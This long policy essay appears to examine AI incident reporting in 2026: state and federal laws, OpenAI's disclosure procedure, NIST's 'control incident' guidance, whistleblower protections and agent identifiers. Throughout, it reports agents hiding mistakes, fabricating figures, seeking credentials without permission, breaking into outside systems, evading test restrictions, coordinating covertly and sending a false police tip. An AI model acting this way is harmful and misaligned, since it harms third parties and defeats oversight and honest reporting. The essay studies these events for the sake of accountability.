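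OpenAI now also supports a broader law, although it opposed SB 1047 and did not back SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

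That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and most of the break-ins that Anthropic found. It would not cover the attack on OpenAI's own network, because there was no outside victim. Nor would it cover the police tip and visa applications, because Claude used forms that were open to anyone. The monitoring requirement might achieve more than the definition, because OpenAI was not using its reasoning monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack, and a legal duty would have made that harder to justify.

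The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the state's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to revisit that definition on their own initiative.

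New York may be able to move faster, because the RAISE Act allows the office that administers it to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The office could ask for counts of unauthorised actions by internal agents without another vote in the legislature. Developers might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature had already considered a broader definition and replaced it.

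## Voluntary disclosure by AI companies and the federal demand for notice

Because reporting laws cover so few of these events, AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to announce and when. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its procedure for deciding this, along with descriptions of six incidents involving its own models. About three weeks later, the White House told AI companies that they had to report incidents to the government, but did not say what would happen to those that didn't.

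### OpenAI's procedure and its first six cases

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said it would publish a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks, according to a Reuters report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. They had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but had seen the wiki episode as a research finding.

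Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. As Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company then puts the case on one of three tracks. It aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer, and OpenAI expects to use it mainly for complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want a case published and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

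In two of the six cases, models hid mistakes or left themselves instructions to disregard their developer. In another, a model looked for credentials it had no permission to use, then made up financial figures when it could not get the real ones. In two others, models put files on public websites without permission. In the last, agents in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal server. The server appears to be the message board that OpenAI had already described at Black Hat in August.

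The earliest case dates from October 2025, so the public heard about it about 11 months later. The new targets might not have shortened that wait much, because the process starts only when an employee flags something. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the October upload until the following August, a six-day target would have saved very little time.

The targets also allow the most time when outsiders are involved. If a model hid its mistakes in training, OpenAI could publish the case within six business days, while a break-in at another organisation would probably go on the slowest track. There are decent reasons for the slower track, since the company has to establish what happened and the victim may need time to fix a weakness. The technical report on Hugging Face came out 27 business days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. But a first notice can be short, and OpenAI's procedure allows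 but does not require one.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that there was no "industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". The Next Web had already objected to a similar claim, because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials. Chen's statement is still largely right about public disclosure, because a company can meet those deadlines without telling the public.

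### Slower disclosures in Australia and at Google

One of OpenAI's agents breached the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

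Fischer and Presta link to a 23 September Fortune article about the Medicare breach. If the government had heard from OpenAI by then, the company must have discovered the breach by late August, about three weeks before it published its six cases, which did not include this breach.

In a similar case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Google disclosed this nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

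Hoefer notes that the false homicide tip sent by Anthropic's model involved at least three different time intervals. The table separates the time a company took to detect an incident from the time it then took to tell the victim and the public.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling the victim | Detection to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 9 days from the start of the attack | Same day | 1 day |
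| Three break-ins from April onwards, found in July (Anthropic) | Up to about 3 months | About 3 days | 6 days |
| January break-in, found in August (Anthropic) | About 7 months | Unclear | Between 1 and 6 weeks |
| False homicide tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Unclear | About a month | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months, possibly counted from the test itself |

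Detection took 72 of the 83 days between the false tip and Anthropic's public report. A rule requiring disclosure immediately after detection would have brought the report forward by only 11 days, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by far more. In the Medicare case, a prompt-notice rule would have helped a great deal, because OpenAI knew about the breach and withheld the news for a month.

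The Australian email also raises the question of whether sending a message counts as notifying the victim. A message to a public inbox may go unread for days, or an official may take it for a hoax. Large government agencies could publish a dedicated address for such notices, but a small business with one shared inbox would still depend on the AI company to find the right person.

### Estimating what remains unpublished

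METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives some idea of how much companies had not announced. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

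METR counted misbehaviour whether or not it led to harm, so a made-up result that a colleague caught the same afternoon could appear alongside an agent giving itself access to a restricted system. Without figures on how much agents were used, the 44 cases also can't show how often agents misbehave.

The true number by May was certainly higher. Claude had broken into outside organisations in January and April, but Anthropic did not find those cases until the summer, so METR could not have included them.

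Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it could work for incidents too. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. If METR's list has M incidents, the companies' own publications have C, and R appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = (M × C) / R

Suppose the four companies had published 20 incidents from the same period, and eight of those were among METR's 44. Only the 44 is a real figure; the others are invented for this example. The estimated total would be 44 × 20 / 8 = 110. The two lists together would contain 56 different incidents, so an estimated 54 would be in neither.

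This would probably be an underestimate. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the companies supplied much of METR's information, so an incident well known inside a company was more likely to end up on both. The method also can't account for incidents too well hidden to appear on either list. Matching the entries would also be difficult when companies describe incidents in general terms and leave out dates.

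Better logs would make the matching easier. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's procedure is faster, but its own teams conduct the reviews.

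### The White House demand

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications that its models had submitted. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of an Axios report. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

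A task force's statement is not a law, and Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A company that ignored the demand might anger the administration, but it probably would not be committing an offence.

The task force's leaders then warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

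Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system. According to Stan, the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and other problems. That could help officials respond to an attack, but the reports would add to public incident records only if the government or the companies published them.

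### What counts as a control incident

The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

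A control incident does not require an outside victim. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, so the message board its staff saw in May would probably qualify. The later attack on OpenAI's own research cluster would qualify much more clearly. The AI Incident Database would usually leave out both, and the state reporting laws probably would not cover them.

The definition also covers cases in which a person made a mistake first. Its examples include an agent exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error", which resembles Anthropic's account of its break-ins in July. Although Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target, that target was a fictional company, and the guidance covers implicit limits as well as written ones. The definition would probably also cover the false homicide tip, since an agent shouldn't need written instructions not to lie to the police.

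A "control near-miss" is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not result in one. Anthropic's open internet connection would have been a near miss if staff had found it before any model used it. Once an agent has used such a connection to get around its restrictions, the event can count as a control incident even if nobody is harmed. Many events that an accident investigator would call near misses are therefore full incidents under the guidance.

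Companies have wide discretion over what counts as "significant" because, under the guidance, they set their own criteria and severity scores. The guidance lists severity scoring among the areas for future work. One developer might count every upload to a public website, while another counts only break-ins, so comparing their totals would be misleading.

The guidance's practices on evidence may be as useful as its definitions. According to Hoefer, it calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of the root cause. METR could not rule out that OpenAI's agents had altered the message board before the company copied it, and a protected log might have settled the question. The guidance also lists notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate practices. A company could notify the government without informing the public, and it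 would break no rule if it did neither.

### What has happened since October

On 2 November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Common standards therefore seem to be at an early stage.

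The independence of the agencies' work is also in question. The guidance came partly from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If the centre receives incident reports, companies may worry that politicians will use them selectively, and the public may wonder whether officials would play down a failure at a favoured company.

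When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). Later that month, the task force recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026).

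That recommendation is mainly about companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, so it would more clearly help a company in Hugging Face's position than one in OpenAI's. Leniency from federal regulators would not stop private lawsuits. As of early December, the task force did not appear to have launched its reporting system or announced penalties for developers that do not report.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons to stay silent

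A company that finds an incident before anyone else can publish it at some cost, or keep quiet and risk a larger cost if it comes out later. Silence is cheaper whenever the cost of exposure multiplied by its probability is less than the cost of publishing. In a hypothetical case where publishing costs $5 million in legal work and lost business, and exposure costs $40 million, silence is cheaper if the probability of exposure is below 12.5%.

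Outsiders can find traces of an incident on a public website, so its chance of discovery may well exceed that probability. The chance may be far below it for an incident inside a training run, unless an employee talks. Self-interest alone would therefore lead companies to disclose mostly what outsiders were likely to discover anyway.

Much of the record from 2026 fits this pattern. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI's six cases fit less well, because some happened inside its own systems, where outsiders would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing those, but it also had something to gain. Chen said the company hoped its disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations", and a company that helps shape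 the rules is more likely to get rules it finds acceptable.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to stay silent, as McGregor warned, and Hoefer notes that a candid report could help prosecutors as well as plaintiffs. Criminal liability looks like a smaller threat for now, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no party is clearly responsible.

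Civil claims are more worrying for the companies, because a plaintiff suing for negligence need not prove that anyone intended the break-in. Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so a developer that had announced three escapes from its test environments would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have expected a fourth. But a developer that had hidden the escapes could look much worse if the records came out in the lawsuit.

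A public share offering puts pressure on a company both to disclose incidents and to withhold them. Under US securities law, investors can sue if the registration document misleads them by omitting a material fact, so a company has good reason to disclose a serious incident before it sells shares. Anthropic publicly disclosed the police tip and the visa applications less than three weeks before it filed for an offering in late October. The timing is weak evidence of its motives, because Anthropic had found the tip only on 28 September and had already told the agencies involved.

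Few of the incidents described here would be material for a company of Anthropic's size, and a company preparing to sell shares may not want to volunteer examples of its models misbehaving. A share offering is therefore more likely to lead a company to disclose a disaster than a near miss.

Competition also discourages disclosure. If OpenAI publishes six incidents and a rival publishes none, customers may conclude that OpenAI's models are more dangerous, even if the rival has not looked for incidents. An enforceable duty on every developer to disclose incidents would reduce that disadvantage, but only if developers also had to monitor their agents, since those that monitored least would otherwise report the fewest incidents.

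## Staff who report from inside AI companies

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day. On 8 October the three published a letter giving their side, and OpenAI defended its decision in a public statement the next morning.

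### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

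Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

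Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, traced the investigation to a September article about Astra, then a new OpenAI model. The article said that Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on and were with Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research. The three deny that they leaked anything to the press or shared confidential information with outsiders.

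Many people who care about privacy use disappearing messages, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. If the messages are gone, the dispute is also harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can easily prove what the researchers told Greenblatt or whether it was harmless.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three dismissed people had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply appears to be public.

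The public evidence shows that OpenAI was looking for a leak and that at least two of the three had worked closely with outsiders, but not that any of them leaked. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. If the person assigned to talk to an evaluator can be fired over how he did it, without a written explanation, his colleagues cannot know what they may safely say.

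### Why employees may be the only witnesses

A company may notice when another company's agent breaks into its systems, but when an agent gets around its restrictions inside a lab and somebody stops it, the only witnesses are employees. By September, Anthropic had still not told the Office of Congressman Casar how often this happened at the company, and only its staff could have disclosed it instead.

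Often very few people know about such an event. If eight employees see a near miss and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an outside authority, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With only two witnesses, it is about 10%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 15%, these figures would be 73% and 28%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues face the same risks and each may expect somebody else to act.

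Employees can also correct a company's official account. For example, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August. The public learned of them from a newspaper a month later.

### Exit agreements and other reasons for silence

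Employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements and may receive much of their pay as company equity. A 2024 dispute at OpenAI showed how a company could combine the two.

Employees leaving OpenAI had to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the periodic sales where they could cash out their equity, so even those who kept it had reason to stay on good terms with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

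The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so in future. It then released most former employees from the ban on criticism, except those it had promised not to criticise in return. The threat of losing equity could still have deterred people from speaking out, even if OpenAI never acted on it, which may well be true. For someone with $2 million in equity, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, and that person would usually gain nothing financially by speaking out.

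In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment agreements. Five senators then asked the company whether the agreements had stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News. That summer the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had removed its bans on criticism and its provisions for cancelling equity.

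Removing those terms did not end the ordinary duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. The agreements could explain this, but so could having little to report, and readers could not tell which was the reason.

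The signatories wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline helps if managers are unaware of a problem, but it is less useful if they have knowingly accepted the problem or if an employee doubts that the company will tolerate the complaint.

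Leopold Aschenbrenner's case gave OpenAI staff some reason to doubt that they could raise concerns safely. The company dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, as thezvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts. This is only his side, but if it is accurate, OpenAI disciplined him for going to its own directors as well as for going to outsiders.

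### Who has legal protection

In the United States, most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a law forbids the motive. California's SB 53 has forbidden some forms of retaliation by frontier developers since January 2026. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would create a national rule. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many European laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

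| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | A violation of federal law, a security lapse that could allow theft of the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | An actual or very likely breach of the AI Act, or an attempt to conceal one |
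| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow covered employee with power to investigate | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| What happens after retaliation | The employee can sue, seek a court order and recover legal fees | The employee can complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay | The employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds |

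SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for staff reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and must normally pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. This process could have helped with the warnings OpenAI missed in 2026, since the people leading the July response did not know what colleagues had seen in May.

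### A near miss that breaks no law

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the agents' message board in May 2026 and wanted to report it to the California Attorney General. The engineer would first have to show that managing the risk of critical safety incidents was part of their job. A member of the safety team probably could, but someone who maintained the servers might not.

The engineer would then need reasonable cause to believe that the message board revealed a danger connected to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. In May, few people could have argued that agents asking one another for files revealed such a danger. The engineer would have a better argument that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own published safety framework. An employee's protection would therefore depend partly on how specific the company's promises were. A framework that promised to pause a test after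 unauthorised communication would give the engineer a violation to report, while a promise to "respond appropriately" would give the engineer much less to report.

The federal bill would suit this case better because it would protect an employee who reported a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law and nobody expected a catastrophe. Still, a court might decide that the message board looked too harmless in May to qualify.

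Under the EU directive, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a warning sign could count as a breach even if the near miss was not a reportable incident. But OpenAI could answer that the Act exempts research and testing before release. Timing would also have been a problem, because Article 87 took effect only on 2 August 2026.

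The EU's voluntary code of practice is broader than the directive because it does not require workers to suspect a breach. It lists not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy safety culture. But employees cannot take a company to court over the code the way they could under the directive.

Whistleblowers are usually better protected after harm has occurred. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office told OpenAI that its agents' break-ins "could be considered a federal crime" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so it could cover an engineer who reported the July attack. The engineer would have had a much weaker claim to protection in May, when a report could have helped prevent the attack.

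### Talking to an outside evaluator

None of the three laws in the table lists a private evaluator such as METR among the people to whom staff may safely report, even if the company invited the evaluator in. A researcher who told METR about the message board would depend on the company's permission, and the company could later say the researcher had exceeded it.

Korbak's account describes this problem. He was OpenAI's contact for METR, but his permission to share information evidently had limits, and he and the company disagree about whether he respected them. If he had given the same information to the Attorney General, and it had met SB 53's test, OpenAI could not lawfully have dismissed him for it. The law can therefore protect someone who takes a concern straight to the authorities more than someone who first tries to settle it with a technical expert.

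SB 53 could still apply to the three dismissals, because it protects some reports to managers. The researchers had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep models' reasoning visible. If they had told a manager about a danger that met the law's test, and could show that telling the manager contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. None appears to have brought such a case by early December.

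A company could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing which staff may speak to an evaluator and what they may discuss. It could also promise not to punish good-faith mistakes. Anthropic's agreement with METR does part of this by allowing employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A similar rule for every outside investigation would help staff more than a general statement that the company welcomes scrutiny.

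### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to control what employees disclose. Internal records may include details that could help attackers, and they may also include a victim's passwords or customer data, which the company has no right to share. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know how a new model works. Free Press Journal reports that weeks before news of the Signal chats, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. A security team that ignored a suspected leak at such a time would have been careless.

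Some commercial secrets are also safety information. If the reports about Astra's design are accurate, its details were valuable to competitors, and outsiders could also have learned from them how hard the model was to monitor. A rule that staff may discuss safety but never trade secrets would not have helped the three researchers decide what to do with a fact that was both.

Letting staff report confidentially to a regulator would address much of the companies' case for secrecy, because officials can examine a secret without publishing it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already allows a limited version of this. It protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect a researcher who is worried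 about something that breaks no law, or one who takes a secret to METR.

The EU AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, through an encrypted system. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report, which is useful because first reports about complicated technical events often leave something out.

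A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel but may not have legal protection. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and an American employee dismissed in California would struggle to use those laws. An employee in OpenAI's or Anthropic's Dublin office would be in a much stronger position. Most of the people who train and test these companies' models work in the United States, so anonymity may matter more to them than the directive.

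Anonymity is also hard to protect when few people know about an event. If eight employees saw a near miss and a report includes a detail that only three of them knew, the company can narrow its search to those three. It could then check who had opened the relevant files or, as OpenAI did, ask to see their phones. Officials can reduce this risk by asking the company for a category of records instead of the one document the employee described.

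### How much staff use these channels

Little information about these reports is public. The AI Office does not appear to have published the number it has received, and OpenAI has released no figures for its hotline. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports every year from 2027. This will be the first regular official count for AI companies, although the law keeps the reports themselves out of the state's public records system.

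Counts of whistleblower reports can be misleading. The SEC's much older whistleblower programme received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The number of reports that alerted officials to an event they had not known about would be more useful than the total, especially alongside the number that came from current employees. The SEC programme also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward, so AI staff will have less reason to come forward.

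## Detecting agents from the receiving end

When an agent acts on another organisation's website, the site's owner may have evidence that the agent's developer doesn't control. In October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and runs benchmarks. The agents were part of a test by Trajectory Labs, a small firm that evaluates AI models. The two organisations published separate reports on the same day in November, so outsiders can read both accounts.

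### Two reports on three events

Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went to Epoch's live website to look for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they returned to the live site twice. This is consistent with the three events counted in Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

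Epoch reported that the agents had probed its site and impersonated its staff, but had accessed no private data. A site's owner is well placed to know this, because its records should show which requests succeeded, but it could not tell from them what the visitor wanted. Without Trajectory's account, Epoch could reasonably have suspected a criminal, since few people would guess that someone had sent software to look for something that wasn't there.

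Trajectory knew about the impossible task and about a weakness in its own supervision that no outsider could have seen. According to Neely, its report describes a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. That helps explain how the firm could miss a problem, but a test that can reach outside websites shouldn't depend on one person being at work. By the time Trajectory set up the copy, it also knew that the agents had been using the live site, so their return was easier to foresee than their first visit.

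Epoch proposes that companies testing AI models should at least get informed consent before a test, actively monitor it and report it fully afterwards. If Trajectory had asked for consent, Epoch could have refused or prepared for the test. But a tester can ask only the organisations it expects its agents to visit, and OpenAI did not expect its agents to visit Hugging Face. Active monitoring would help more with unplanned visits.

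No regulator required either report. Neely argues that both organisations were open because each could be sure the other would publish, though he concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both had reputations to protect. His argument is plausible for Epoch, which studies AI and has an audience. It is much weaker for a village sports club whose website nobody monitors, because the club would have to notice the visit and work out who was behind it before it could pressure the tester.

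### What a website owner can see

When someone opens a web page, the site's server can record the time, the page and the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. It also receives a line of text naming the browser and its version, but the visitor's software writes that line and can put anything in it. An agent that operates an ordinary browser sends the same details as a person using the same browser.

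An IP address often isn't enough to show whether a visitor is an agent or who is running it. If the agent runs in a data centre, the address belongs to a cloud computing company. Only that company can tell which customer was using the address at the time, and it will usually want a legal order before naming them. People also browse through data centres when their employer or a privacy service routes their traffic that way, so such an address doesn't prove that the visitor was software. An agent on somebody's laptop shares an address with the rest of the household.

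A site that could recognise every agent would still have to decide which ones were a problem. Many agents visit because a customer has asked them to compare prices or book a room. Matias and Zhang report that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

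Sites that require accounts have more information to act on when an agent misbehaves, including a list of people to contact that a site without accounts would lack. After its test agents acted maliciously on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, UK AISI notified the company. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The two organisations then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had interacted with.

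Outside researchers can sometimes find patterns in agent activity by examining the records of a service that many agents have used. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined records from a web security service and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They also identified three attempted hacks in May and June against public data providers, namely the University of New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They published their findings on 23 September, three to four months after the attempts. They traced the agents' activity back to at least 6 March, and possibly to November 2025, but could link only some of it to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

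Even when someone notices an agent's activity, both the model and its operator can remain unknown. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public list of agent activity on the internet, includes an October entry about searches of five historical newspaper archives. The entry describes the searches as a possible new task for agents, with "Model and operator unknown". Another entry from the same day names several models, including MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.5, that tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Knowing the model may still not reveal who ran it, particularly if anyone can download it.

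Even so, GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research of this kind and public disclosures, not through reporting laws.

### How an agent identifier would work

An agent identifier is a code that would let the recipient of a request find out who is responsible for the agent that sent it. One version would work like this:

1. The operator (the person or organisation running the agent) registers with an issuer, which checks the operator's identity. The issuer could be the model's developer, the company that hosts the agent or an independent registry.
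2. The agent's software adds the identifier and the time to each request, then signs the request with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The website looks up a matching public key, which the issuer has published, and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed the request and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
4. If the agent causes trouble, the website's owner sends the identifier and the time to the issuer. The issuer looks up the operator, who can then search for the transcript.

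The website would need to know the operator's name only if something went wrong. Signing is not a great technical obstacle, because a standard for it, HTTP Message Signatures, has existed since 2024. If Claude's false homicide tip had carried an identifier and the police website had saved it, detectives could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July.

Agent identifiers depend on the operator's cooperation. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the identifier off, and the website will receive what looks like a request from a person. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits, 20,000 of them from agents, and 80% of the agent visits carry identifiers. The other 4,000 agent visits are mixed in with 80,000 human visits. If the site blocked every visit without an identifier, about 95% of the visits it blocked would be from people.

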